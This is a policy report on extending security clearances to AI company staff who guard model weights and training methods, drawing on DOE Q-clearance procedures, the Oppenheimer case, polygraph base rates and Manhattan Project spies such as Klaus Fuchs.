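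GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the clearance statistics for the third quarter of fiscal 2024 were inaccurate and incomplete, partly because DCSA made a calculation error. It also found that they left out some of the time spent opening a case. Because DOE adjudicates its own cases, a Q clearance may take more or less time than a contractor's Top Secret clearance.

AI companies would join a growing queue. DCSA had 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 and more than 152,000 by the April to June quarter. Part of the increase came from continuous vetting, because alerts about people who already hold clearances create new cases for investigators.

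The council estimates that about 80% of federal workers start work before the final decision, after a preliminary check of their forms, fingerprints and some databases, although only about half of agencies had supplied data. This does not help much with Restricted Data, because section 145 still requires the full investigation unless an exception applies. A new employee can take the job but must do work that does not involve Restricted Data until the clearance arrives.

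### Graded vetting in AI proposals

Most proposals for clearing AI staff do not go into this much detail. The most developed scheme comes from the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI companies. Security Level 5 is the highest level on a scale that RAND published in 2024. Protection at this level could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable states, staffed by around a thousand skilled people and with a budget of up to $1 billion.

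*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, would require a company to assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, and review the assignments every year. The level would depend on the job's access to the most capable models and to the infrastructure that protects them.

Everyone would complete a private version of the SF-86. Levels 4 and 5 would add interviews with the employee and references. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Obligations would also increase with level. Staff at the lowest two levels would sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. At level 3 they would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at level 4 they would also have to report travel. Staff at level 5 would accept restrictions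 that continue after they leave.

The draft requires the top level for weight custodians and for anyone who enters a "Red Zone" without an escort. Red Zones are the areas where a company stores or processes protected information, and two authorised people must always be present in them. Visitors from suppliers and staff at level 4 would need an escort.

That second requirement could put many more people in the top level than the word "custodian" suggests. The draft places every terminal on the protected network inside a Red Zone, and researchers would use that network to develop and test models. Even a researcher who never touches the weights would need SenL-5 or a constant escort. The task force may not intend this, but a company that followed the draft literally would have to clear much of its research staff at the highest level.

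A private version of the SF-86 is also weaker than the original, because the company can search only sources that private employers may lawfully use and a false answer does not carry the same criminal penalty. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and leave open whether it can be good enough without government help. They also have no settled method for screening non-citizens to an equivalent standard.

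Gekker and colleagues prefer to adapt government checks. In their agenda of July 2026, experts ranked this tenth for cost-effectiveness among the possible priorities. Gekker and colleagues want several levels of clearance, each giving access to particular systems, communication channels and weights. Their chapter on background checks does not say which jobs would need each level. It applies to staff who handle sensitive weights, training data, company code, new algorithmic techniques or research that matters to national security, a much wider group than the people who look after the weights.

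They describe two ways for the government to vet AI researchers. It could extend its ordinary clearances to those in sensitive jobs, which would also let companies receive classified warnings about threats. Or it could run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. The selected checks would be simpler to introduce and would cover the main thing a private employer cannot find out.

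Gekker and colleagues argue that commercial checks are too weak, citing North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs in the United States. A Tier 5 investigation would probably expose such a person, because an investigator meets the applicant and speaks to people who knew them years ago. But a careful identity check might also be enough, and it would cost far less. The case is therefore better evidence for giving everyone a light check than for investigating everyone in depth.

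### A sizing example

Suppose that an AI company has 3,000 staff. All the numbers about the company are illustrative:

- 150 people can move the weights. They run the storage and computing clusters or hold the encryption keys.
- 850 people can see unreleased models or training methods.
- The other 2,000 work in sales, legal affairs, customer products and so on.

The company could clear everyone to the standard of a Q clearance or clear only the 150. The calculation uses DCSA's Tier 5 price and the average wait of 243 days. It assumes the company replaces or adds a fifth of each group every year, and it ignores the citizenship rule, which would disqualify some staff.

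| | Clear all 3,000 | Clear only the 150 |
|---|---|---|
| First investigations | $17.67 million | $883,500 |
| Continuous vetting, per year | $250,200 | $12,510 |
| New hires to clear, per year | 600 | 30 |
| New hires waiting at any time | about 400 | about 20 |

The last row is the number of hires per year multiplied by the wait as a fraction of a year. For 600 hires this is 600 × 243/365, or about 400. Each person waits eight months under either rule, but if everyone must be cleared, 20 times as many people are waiting at any time.

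A company that trains frontier models can easily afford $17.67 million, but the waiting costs more. If an employee costs the company $500,000 a year and is half as useful while waiting, keeping 400 employees waiting costs $100 million a year in lost work. Investigating those 600 new hires costs about $3.5 million. Under the narrower rule, waiting costs about $5 million a year.

A rule like section 145 would be hardest to follow at the start, when nobody would have a clearance and the company would have to either stop its protected work for eight months or let people continue provisionally. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access if the company adds other controls during the vetting. A company that cleared everyone would need these controls for 3,000 staff, compared with 150 if it cleared only the top tier.

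One company's cases would hardly affect the national queue. But if ten companies of this size sought clearances for everyone, they would add 30,000 cases, about a fifth of DCSA's current backlog.

Clearing only the top tier therefore looks like the obvious choice. Khawam and Schnabel expect that most AI company employees will never need the technical information that export law controls, and RAND's 2024 study of model weight security recommended reducing the number of people with access to the weights. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly strict personnel rules can make a company less attractive to talented staff.

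#### If ordinary staff can read the code

The narrower rule works only if the tiers match what people can access. Software companies often let engineers read most of the shared code to help them fix problems and reuse each other's work. In an AI company, that code may contain the training methods. If all 3,000 employees can read it, the company has cleared only 5% of the people who could give those methods away.

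Suppose one employee in a thousand would pass secrets to a foreign government, and clearances catch every such person. No real investigation is that good, so the assumption favours clearances. The chance that a group of *n* uncleared people contains at least one person who would pass secrets is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Who can read the training code | Who has a clearance | Uncleared readers | Chance of at least one spy |
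|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 | Nobody | 3,000 | 95% |
| All 3,000 | The 150 | 2,850 | 94% |
| The 1,000 who work on models | The 150 | 850 | 57% |

Clearing the 150 barely changes the result while everyone can read the code. Restricting access to the code changes it much more and requires no background investigations. The weights are better protected in this example because everyone who can move them has a clearance. But a rival that learns the training methods and has enough chips can train a similar model.

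People who can change the code can also endanger the weights. An engineer without permission to move the weights might alter a program that runs on the same computers so that it copies them. To prevent this, the Security Level 5 draft allows only tested and signed code to run near the weights.

Unreleased models raise a similar problem. Khawam and Schnabel point out that an employee could get an internal model to produce controlled technical information that isn't in any file. They recommend logging prompts and responses, because file-access records would miss this. When deciding whom to clear, the company would have to count everyone who can query such a model, including product testers or sales staff with early access.

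Supporters of clearing everyone can argue that these boundaries are hard to draw and that employees easily break them. People change teams, copy documents into the wrong folder and talk over lunch. Such mistakes do less damage if everyone has a clearance. This argument is strongest for a small company where nearly everyone works on the models. It is weaker in the example, where two-thirds of the staff don't work on the models and the company would be paying for 2,000 deep investigations that it could avoid by managing its files properly.

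The company would do better to restrict the code and the internal models first, and then clear the 1,000 people who still need them. That would cost about $5.9 million, with about 133 new hires waiting at any time. Giving the 850 a Tier 3 investigation instead would reduce the total to about $1.3 million before any extra interviews. But their average wait would fall only from 243 days to 197, and investigators would not interview most of them.

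## Judging the file, refusing access and hearing appeals

Once the investigators have reported, DOE officials adjudicate the case. Since June 2017, they have used the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4, as every other federal agency does. The Director of National Intelligence issued the guidelines as Security Executive Agent, the head of clearance policy for the whole government.

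### The thirteen guidelines

Each guideline describes a concern, then lists facts that may disqualify a person and facts that may outweigh the disqualifying ones. The table gives examples of both.

| Guideline | What may disqualify | What may outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, sabotage or terrorism | Brief involvement out of curiosity or academic interest |
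| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, friends or property abroad that someone could use to apply pressure | Casual contact, or much deeper ties in the United States |
| C. Foreign preference | Serving another country's interests; hiding a foreign passport | Dual citizenship that comes only from birth or parents |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Crimes, or secrets that invite blackmail | Conduct that is private, consensual and discreet |
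| E. Personal conduct | Lying to investigators, breaking rules | Correcting a false answer before anyone challenges it |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, unfiled tax returns, unexplained wealth | Illness or job loss, with a repayment plan |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drink-driving, drunkenness at work | Treatment and a record of moderation |
| H. Drug involvement | Illegal use, misuse of prescriptions | Long abstinence and a signed promise |
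| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that impairs judgement | Effective treatment |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offences, even without a charge | Time and evidence of rehabilitation |
| K. Handling protected information | Careless or deliberate disclosure | Poor training; an accident promptly reported |
| L. Outside activities | Work that conflicts with security duties | Stopping when told of the conflict |
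| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorised entry, copying or changes | Minor misuse to get work done faster |

Adjudicators apply these guidelines to the "whole person". They consider how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, why they did it and whether they are likely to do it again. One serious problem, or several small ones together, can justify a refusal. Seeing a therapist cannot by itself count against anyone.

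An adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt "in favor of the national security", which means against the applicant. DOE's rules limit this by requiring approval if the file contains no adverse information. If it contains any, the applicant has to persuade the adjudicator that the problem is under control.

Officials can also approve someone with a warning, or on conditions such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements. The Bond Amendment, a 2008 law, limits their discretion by forbidding agencies to clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. Unless the agency justifies a waiver, the law also bars access to Restricted Data for anyone who has served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, been dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, or been legally found mentally incompetent.

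### A case from notice to appeal

*Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016), Part 710 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out how DOE handles a doubtful case. Suppose an engineer at a weapons laboratory has a Q clearance. A routine record check shows a drink-driving arrest, and she then admits she has not filed tax returns for two years. Guidelines F, G and J all apply.

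A local security director first arranges an interview and may also ask for a mental health evaluation. Many problems could be resolved at this stage. If this one isn't, the director recommends suspension to a senior official called the Manager, who has two working days to decide. While suspended, the engineer has no access to secrets or nuclear material and cannot enter security areas alone. The notice gives her the reasons only in general terms.

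If DOE decides to proceed, it sends her a letter describing the information against her in as much detail as national security permits. She has 20 days to ask for a hearing. If she doesn't ask, the Manager decides from the file.

An Administrative Judge, a DOE attorney who holds a Q clearance, conducts the hearing. Another DOE attorney presents the department's case and must bring out facts in her favour as well as against her. She can call witnesses and have a lawyer, whom she must pay herself. She might bring her tax receipts, a counsellor and a colleague who has seen her turn down drinks for a year. The hearing is closed to the public.

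Someone whose clearance is in question can normally cross-examine anyone who testifies against her. The judge may still consider a statement from a confidential informant, or a classified record that she cannot see, if senior officials certify that this is necessary. She then receives a summary, and the judge must take into account that she could not challenge the original. In such a case, the Secretary of Energy can personally make the final decision to refuse access.

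The judge must make a finding on each allegation and explain it in writing. The judge may not consider how much a programme would suffer without the person whose clearance is under review.

Either side can appeal to a panel of three DOE headquarters employees, only one of whom may come from the security field. The panel considers only the existing record. Its decision is final, although a person refused access can ask for reconsideration after a year. To do so, they need a job offer that requires a clearance, plus either new evidence or convincing proof of reform.

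If every step before the judge's decision took the full time allowed, a suspended clearance holder would wait about six months from suspension, plus the time needed to produce a transcript. But these limits are targets that DOE can miss without affecting the result. An AI company that copied the procedure would need to decide what suspended researchers do during those months and whether to keep paying them.

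### The Oppenheimer case

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Manhattan Project designed the first atomic bombs. Army security officers knew that his wife and brother had belonged to the Communist Party and that he had supported left-wing causes, and they advised against clearing him. On 20 July 1943 General Groves ordered them to clear him anyway because he was "absolutely essential" to the project. Part 710 now forbids a judge to clear someone for that reason.

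A more serious matter the same year involved Haakon Chevalier, a friend of Oppenheimer's who taught French literature at Berkeley. Chevalier had told Oppenheimer that an acquaintance could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months before telling security officers about the acquaintance, invented a story about approaches to three other scientists, and named Chevalier only when Groves ordered him to.

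The AEC examined J. Robert Oppenheimer's file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. By then he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the AEC. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. President Truman overruled that advice in January 1950.

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered Oppenheimer's access to secrets cut off while officials investigated. In December Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, who had opposed Oppenheimer over the hydrogen bomb, told him that the AEC was suspending his clearance. The letter of charges dealt mostly with Communist associations and the Chevalier affair. Its last charge alleged that he had continued to oppose the hydrogen bomb project after Truman approved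 it.

A board of three men heard J. Robert Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. They unanimously considered him loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission's commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one, although his consulting contract was due to expire the next day and they could have let it lapse without ruling on him.

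#### Security and the hydrogen bomb

The majority of commissioners based their ruling against Oppenheimer on his associations and on "fundamental defects" of character, citing above all his lies to security officers in 1943. Under today's guidelines those lies would raise a real concern about personal conduct, especially since he did not correct them promptly. The majority expressly said that he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory therefore oversimplifies when it attributes the ruling to his progressive associations and his opposition to the bomb, and describes it as unrelated to any security violation.

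Still, the security case had a large weakness because little in it was new. Groves had known most of the facts in 1943, and the AEC had reviewed them in 1947. Oppenheimer had since spent years with access to some of the country's most important secrets, and no reliable evidence has emerged that he gave any away. Defenders of the ruling can reply that the old facts needed a new look because Eisenhower had tightened the clearance standard in April 1953, but the tighter standard cannot explain why the security charges included Oppenheimer's policy advice.

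The procedure was also unfair. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed reports of his talks with his lawyers to the AEC. The board studied FBI files that his lawyers were not allowed to see. After the hearing, the AEC's general manager sent the commissioners a new argument against him that the defence had no chance to answer.

The Department of Energy vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) 1954 decision against Oppenheimer on 16 December 2022, 55 years after his death. *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) gives as the main reason a flawed process that broke the AEC's own regulations. According to the laboratory's account, the order also found that the AEC seemed more interested in discrediting him than in protecting secrets. These findings show that an agency can use real security concerns to get rid of an adviser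 it disagrees with, and that correcting this can take 68 years. They do not establish that a fair board would have cleared Oppenheimer.

### What a court will review

In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court heard the case of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who ran a company with Navy contracts. The government revoked his clearance over alleged Communist associations, relying partly on statements from people he could not identify or question. His employer could no longer use him, and he became a draughtsman for much lower pay.

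The Court ruled for Greene because neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorised a system in which people could lose their jobs without a chance to confront their accusers. It did not decide whether the Constitution forbids such a system. Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which gave contractors' employees a right to cross-examine witnesses, with exceptions. DOE's rules on informants and classified records come from that order.

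*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) limited review much further. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a nuclear submarine base. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because the job required one. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could check whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the refusal was justified.

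The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about what someone might do, which outsiders are badly placed to second-guess. It left Congress free to provide for fuller review. SEAD 4 creates no rights enforceable in court. People can still sue over some constitutional or procedural violations, but someone who had a fair hearing and still received a bad decision usually has no further appeal.

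Under *Egan*, an AI researcher refused a government clearance would have little chance of overturning the refusal in court. If an AI company did its own vetting, ordinary employment law would apply, but most American employees have no right to a hearing before they lose their jobs.

### Why screening for rare spies mostly catches loyal people

Adjudicators also have to decide how much weight to give a warning sign. The best-known calculation concerns the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Congress expanded polygraph testing at DOE after the 1999 espionage allegations against the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee. DOE then asked the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, to review the evidence on polygraph testing.

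The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. They take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which means a randomly chosen spy has a 90% chance of looking more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee. The council thought a real screening polygraph could not be that accurate. Examiners can choose a low failing threshold to catch most of the spies, or a high one so that most loyal employees pass.

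If three of an AI company's 3,000 staff are spies, the proportion is the same, so its results are 0.3 times the council's. Fractional results are averages over many such companies.

| | 10,000 employees, ten spies | 3,000 AI staff, three insiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Low threshold** | | |
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2.4 |
| Loyal people who fail | 1,598 | 479.4 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 0.6 |
| **High threshold** | | |
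| Spies who fail | 2 | 0.6 |
| Loyal people who fail | 39 | 11.7 |
| Spies who pass | 8 | 2.4 |

With the low threshold, the company would have to suspect about 482 people to find two or three insiders. With the high threshold, it would suspect only 12 but probably miss most of the insiders.

Most people who fail are loyal, because loyal employees vastly outnumber spies. If *p* is the proportion of spies, *d* the proportion of spies who fail and *f* the proportion of loyal people who fail, then the chance that someone who fails is a spy is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). At the low threshold, *p* is 0.001, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, so the chance is about one in 200. For half of those who fail to be spies, *f* would have to fall 200-fold, to about 0.0008.

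Real results would probably be worse. All 57 studies that the National Research Council used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually staged crimes. A screening question such as "Have you ever revealed classified information?" is much vaguer, and an honest person may worry about a half-forgotten remark. Spies can also train to beat the test. The council concluded that DOE should not rely on polygraphs to screen employees, though it thought they might deter some people and prompt others to confess. SEAD 4 also forbids officials to act against someone based only on the examiner's reading of the charts.

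#### What this leaves open about background checks

An AI company cannot use the table to judge how well background checks work, because nobody has comparable figures for them. Neither *d* nor *f* is easy to measure. A spy who passes an investigation looks like a loyal employee until someone catches him, and a person who fails never gets the access that would show whether he would have misused it.

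A background investigation looks for debts, lies and divided loyalties that might lead to trouble later. An applicant can answer most of what it finds, for example by showing that a debt came from a hospital bill, whereas she cannot explain away a jump in her pulse during a polygraph. An investigation may also be worth having if it deters foreign agents from applying, which a count of people who failed would not show.

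The consequences of a false alarm matter too. Refusing to employ 482 people would ruin a company of 3,000. At DCSA's prices, interviewing each of them and four people who know each one would cost about $1.4 million, which is affordable. But that would help only if the interviews could distinguish the insiders from the rest. The council pointed out that doctors often follow a crude test with a more accurate one, and that no more accurate test existed to follow the polygraph. It saw good theoretical reasons to combine several methods, but found no serious research on how well this works.

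The arithmetic does apply to any weak sign of disloyalty. If officials refuse everyone with a foreign bank account or an unhappy work history, nearly everyone they refuse will be loyal, because nearly all applicants are. Resolving doubt in favour of national security works like setting a low threshold for refusal. That rule makes most sense for the few people who could copy a model's weights on their own, and much less for a large research staff whose access the company can limit in other ways.

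### Which guidelines suit AI staff

Guideline K needs almost no change, since it already covers a company's proprietary information. Someone who took source code from a previous employer might do the same to the next one. Guidelines E and M also fit well, because they cover lying to investigators and getting around computer controls, which are relevant at any company with valuable files.

The financial guideline needs adapting. Sudden wealth is a warning sign in a civil servant, but AI staff may legitimately become rich when their company's shares rise in value. Investigators would have to compare an employee's spending with share sales as well as salary. Debt still matters, because people with millions in shares they can't yet sell may be short of cash.

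Guideline H, which covers drug use, could exclude people for reasons that have little to do with theft. California permits recreational cannabis, but federal law does not, and the Bond Amendment allows no waiver for a current illegal user. A company free to write its own rules could ask about drug use only where it impairs work or exposes someone to blackmail. The same limit would suit the guidelines on alcohol and sexual behaviour.

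Guidelines A to C assume loyalty to one country. They would need much more rewriting for a company whose researchers come from many countries, and they barely cover domestic rivals. An AI guideline on conflicts of interest should cover secret job talks with a competitor, investments in one, and plans to start a company using the employer's methods.

Two more additions would address risks specific to AI. One would cover employees who may want to release model weights because they believe everyone should have them, the kind of insider that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. The other would cover employees who might give an AI agent their passwords or turn off its monitoring to save time. In both cases, adjudicators should ask what the person has done or agreed to do. Support for open models is a political opinion, and many people who hold it would never steal weights.

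A scheme meant to stop dangerous research would need additional criteria, because none of the thirteen guidelines covers reckless risk-taking in experiments. Adjudicators could also consider whether a scientist has ignored safety rules, but they would struggle to predict who will choose a dangerous project that no rule yet forbids.

### Could revocation silence people who warn about safety?

Several guidelines, as written, could be used against a critic. Guideline K treats giving protected information to journalists as a security concern. Guideline E covers breaking a written promise to an employer, which could include a confidentiality agreement. Guideline L extends to unpaid work for any organisation that publishes on defence or "protected technology", so an employee who volunteers for an AI policy group might have to explain that work.

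Aschenbrenner, who wants AI researchers to hold clearances, has had a dispute of this kind himself. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that OpenAI had dismissed him for sharing a document with outside researchers, after he had warned its board about poor security. OpenAI denied that the warning was the reason. Under a clearance system, the company could also have reported the sharing as a security violation. If he had then lost his clearance, he could have been kept out of every company that required one, not just OpenAI.

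A recent case shows how the power to revoke clearances could be misused. TRT World's *Gabbard revokes 37 security clearances over Obama-era Russia intel report* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials in August 2025. One of them had been the National Security Agency's first chief AI officer. Gabbard accused them of politicising or mishandling intelligence. Mishandling, if it happened, would fall under the guidelines. But the list also included people who had signed a public statement in 2019 supporting an impeachment inquiry into President Trump, which is not a reason to revoke a clearance under any of the thirteen guidelines.

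Part 710 forbids officials to use clearance procedures to threaten or punish people for exercising their legal rights, and officials who do so face discipline. Someone who believes that a suspension is retaliation for a protected disclosure can take the matter to DOE's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, and later appeal outside the department. But the clearance case continues in the meantime, so the person may have lost the job by the time the Inspector General reports.

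If Congress let AI employees sue companies that fire them for reporting a danger, a company could still answer that it fired a researcher because she no longer had a clearance. Under *Egan*, a court might refuse to examine why she had lost it.

An AI scheme could reduce the risk with rules that the nuclear system has only in part:

- The company would report facts, and an independent official would decide. A manager whose project the employee has criticised would have no part in the decision.
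- The law would name a government office with cleared staff to receive warnings about dangerous AI work, including work that is legal. An employee could then describe secret details without going to the press.
- Advice against building or releasing a system would never count as adverse information. This would have removed the last charge against Oppenheimer.
- If a case began soon after a warning, the government would have to show that it would have brought the case anyway.
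- Congress would allow a court to review claims of retaliation, as *Egan* permits it to do.

When an employee who may lose access files a safety complaint, the system can suspend her access immediately but keep paying her, and delay the final decision until the watchdog reports. This protects the files even if, as security officials may fear, a real spy files a complaint to avoid losing access. The spy would gain only a few months' salary. An honest employee would still lose access to the project she was worried about, so the watchdog should secure the relevant records on the day she complains.

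These rules would not protect someone who publishes a model's weights or a secret training method to prove a point. They would make it easier to distinguish that person from an employee who reported a danger to the proper office and then found her old tax returns under review.

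## Testing the system against the spies it missed

Fair rules for judging a file don't help if the file leaves out something important, or if officials see a warning in it and go ahead anyway. Both happened with the spies who gave the Soviet Union atomic bomb secrets. The best known, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, spied in the United States before the AEC took over in January 1947 and introduced the Q clearance. His case therefore tests wartime vetting and American trust in an ally's checks. Two later spies held Q clearances, so their cases test the present system more directly.

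### Klaus Fuchs

#### A communist in Bristol and Edinburgh

Fuchs was a student in Germany when he broke with the Social Democrats in 1932 and joined the Communist Party, according to History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*. He fled to Britain when the Nazis took power in 1933. He earned a doctorate in physics at Bristol and then worked in Edinburgh under Max Born, a founder of quantum mechanics.

British officials soon received a 1934 German report that identified Fuchs as a communist, but they discounted it because it came from the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police. They had some reason to, since the Nazis called many of their opponents communists, but the report was correct. Prime Minister Clement Attlee later claimed that someone had looked into it, but *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003) reported that the files of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, contradict him.

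Several of Fuchs's colleagues could have confirmed the report. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a blog post by an independent researcher who is very critical of these colleagues, collects what they later wrote. Nevill Mott, Fuchs's supervisor at Bristol, remembered him playing the prosecutor in a reading of one of Stalin's show trials, "with a cold venom". Born wrote that Fuchs never hid his communism and passionately supported the Soviet Union in its war with Finland. Another physicist recalled belonging to the same communist cell as Fuchs. Three separate recollections are hard to dismiss, though Fuchs's imprisonment for spying may have sharpened people's memories of his politics.

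#### Cleared because the project needed him

In 1940 the British government interned Fuchs as an enemy alien and sent him to Canada. He came back in January 1941. Rudolf Peierls, another physicist from Germany, wanted him in Birmingham to work on Tube Alloys, the codename for the British bomb project. Officials said Peierls could not tell Fuchs what the work was for. Peierls objected that a theorist who did not know the aim would be useless to him. He told them there was "no half-way house", according to Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, and they gave way.

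Fuchs started work in May 1941, and Coldspur argues that he received full clearance only months later. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *What did you do to them Klaus?*, found in MI5's files that the service had concerns about him. The government cleared him anyway, with Peierls vouching for him. Officials also cleared many other scientists with communist sympathies whom they would have refused in peacetime, because winning the war came first.

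The decision was less foolish than it now looks. Britain feared a German bomb, and a communist refugee from the Nazis was very unlikely to help Germany build one. From June 1941 the Soviet Union was an ally. But officials failed to consider that Fuchs would still know the secrets when the alliance ended. After the war John Collard, an MI5 officer, complained that Britain now had people in secret work whose loyalty "in the changed circumstances of today must be considered dubious".

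Accounts differ on when Fuchs began to spy. Spartacus Educational cites a Soviet document that gives August 1941, MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* gives late 1941, and The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* gives 1942. All three dates fall after he had joined the project. He volunteered his help to an exiled German communist, who put him in touch with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. From 1942 he met a GRU agent, Ursula Beurton, in Banbury and handed her secret documents.

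He later explained that he thought the Soviet Union had a right to know about the bomb. Dick White, a future head of MI5, called his motives "relatively speaking pure" compared with those of spies who worked for money. Much of a modern clearance investigation looks for debts, blackmail and unexplained wealth, but only an examination of his politics could have exposed him.

#### America takes Britain's word

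In 1943 Britain merged its bomb project with the American one and sent a team of scientists to the United States. General Groves accepted a British assurance that the government had vetted them, and his officers did not vet them again. The assurance did not mention the doubts British officials had raised during the vetting.

Fuchs worked first in New York, on separating uranium by gaseous diffusion, and from August 1944 at Los Alamos, on the plutonium bomb. His courier, whom he knew only as "Raymond", was Harry Gold, an American who had worked for the Soviet Union since 1934. In New York, Fuchs gave Gold reports on the diffusion process. In Santa Fe in June 1945, about six weeks before the first atomic test, he gave him a description of the plutonium bomb. According to MI5, the Soviet Union combined Fuchs's information with that of other spies to build what was effectively a copy of the bomb.

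#### Surveillance at Harwell

Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the country's new atomic research centre. Late that year Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, told MI5 he was worried about Fuchs. MI5 reviewed the old allegations that he was a communist and watched him for several months from January 1947. It found nothing incriminating, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts.

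He kept his post and later resumed spying. In November 1947 he went to Washington as a British delegate to a conference on which wartime atomic secrets to release. The AEC now had its own clearance system, but it still accepted Britain's assurances about British delegates.

#### Venona and the confession

Venona, a secret American and British effort to decipher Soviet cables from the 1940s, exposed Fuchs. The codebreakers could read some of the cables because the Soviets had used their codes carelessly. In 1949 MI5 learned from Venona that a member of the British team in America, codenamed REST and later CHARLES, had passed documents to the Soviet Union in 1944. MI5 soon had two main suspects, Fuchs and Peierls.

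Peierls's background looked at least as suspicious as Fuchs's. He too came from Germany, his wife was Russian, and he had visited the Soviet Union in 1937. MI5 had opened his letters for a few months in 1947 and found nothing of interest. Neither MI5's inquiries nor any later evidence has shown that Peierls was a spy, so a points system based on background could easily have ranked him above Fuchs.

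From July 1949 MI5 opened Fuchs's letters and tapped his telephone, again without result. It could not use the cables in court without revealing that it had read them, so it needed a confession. Fuchs's father took a university post in communist East Germany, which gave an MI5 interrogator, William Skardon, a pretext for talking to Fuchs. In December Skardon told Fuchs that MI5 knew he had spied. Fuchs denied it, then confessed in January 1950. He pleaded guilty to four charges on 1 March, at a trial that lasted an hour and a half, and the judge gave him the maximum sentence of 14 years. He left prison in 1959 and moved to East Germany.

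#### Would today's checks have stopped him?

Fuchs was not an American citizen, so today he could get at most limited access, after an investigation of the previous ten years. In 1943 that investigation would have gone back to 1933, the year he left Germany. Investigators could not have questioned anyone in Nazi Germany about his party membership, but interviews in Bristol and Edinburgh would probably have revealed his politics.

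A better investigation would have given officials a stronger warning about Fuchs, but it is less clear that they would have acted on it. Groves cleared Oppenheimer in 1943 despite a similar warning, and as far as anyone knows Oppenheimer gave nothing away. British officials made the same choice about Fuchs, and he betrayed them. Even a stronger warning would not have shown officials which of the two men to trust.

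### The other wartime spies

Fuchs was one of at least six people who spied on the atomic project from inside it. The table compares the other five.

| Spy and place of work | Check made | What a fuller check could have found | When the spying began | How the spy was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May, physicist, Montreal | British wartime check, then a senior colleague's word | A communist meeting in 1938, already in MI5's records | Possibly an agent before he had access; passed atomic secrets in 1945 | Defection of a Soviet clerk, 1945 |
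| Theodore Hall, physicist, Los Alamos | American wartime check | Left-wing student friends, but no contact with Soviet intelligence | After about nine months at Los Alamos | Venona; public since 1995 |
| David Greenglass, Army machinist, Los Alamos | American wartime check | Membership of the Young Communist League | After he had access | Harry Gold's confession, 1950 |
| George Koval, Army technician, Oak Ridge and Dayton | American wartime check | Eight years in the Soviet Union | Before: the GRU sent him | Long after he left in 1948; public in the 2000s |
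| Oscar Seborer, Army technician, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | American wartime check | Brothers and a sister with communist ties | Unclear, but by 1945 | FBI informant, 1955; public since 2019 |

No personnel check exposed any of these spies. The Americans and the British learned of them from Soviet cables, a defector, an informant or another spy's confession. The public learned about Koval mainly from Russia, which made him a national hero in 2007.

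Nunn May's case repeated the mistake made with Fuchs. In December 1944 Groves noticed that Nunn May had made four long visits to an atomic laboratory near Chicago and asked the British to look at the arrangement. James Chadwick, who led the British team and had once supervised Nunn May's doctorate, interviewed him. In January 1945 Chadwick told Groves that Nunn May was "exceptionally reliable and close-mouthed", according to American records cited in *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009). At about the same time, Moscow told its officers in Canada to put Nunn May to work. Nunn May gave them a survey of atomic research in North America and two tiny samples of uranium.

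In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with about 100 secret documents that implicated May. British intelligence sent the papers to Kim Philby, who headed its section for catching Soviet spies but was himself a Soviet agent, and he passed their contents to Moscow. May then missed a meeting with a Soviet contact in London at which MI5 might have caught him in the act. He confessed in February 1946 when questioned about that meeting, and was sentenced to ten years in prison. An AI company would have the same weakness if it investigated its researchers more carefully than its security staff.

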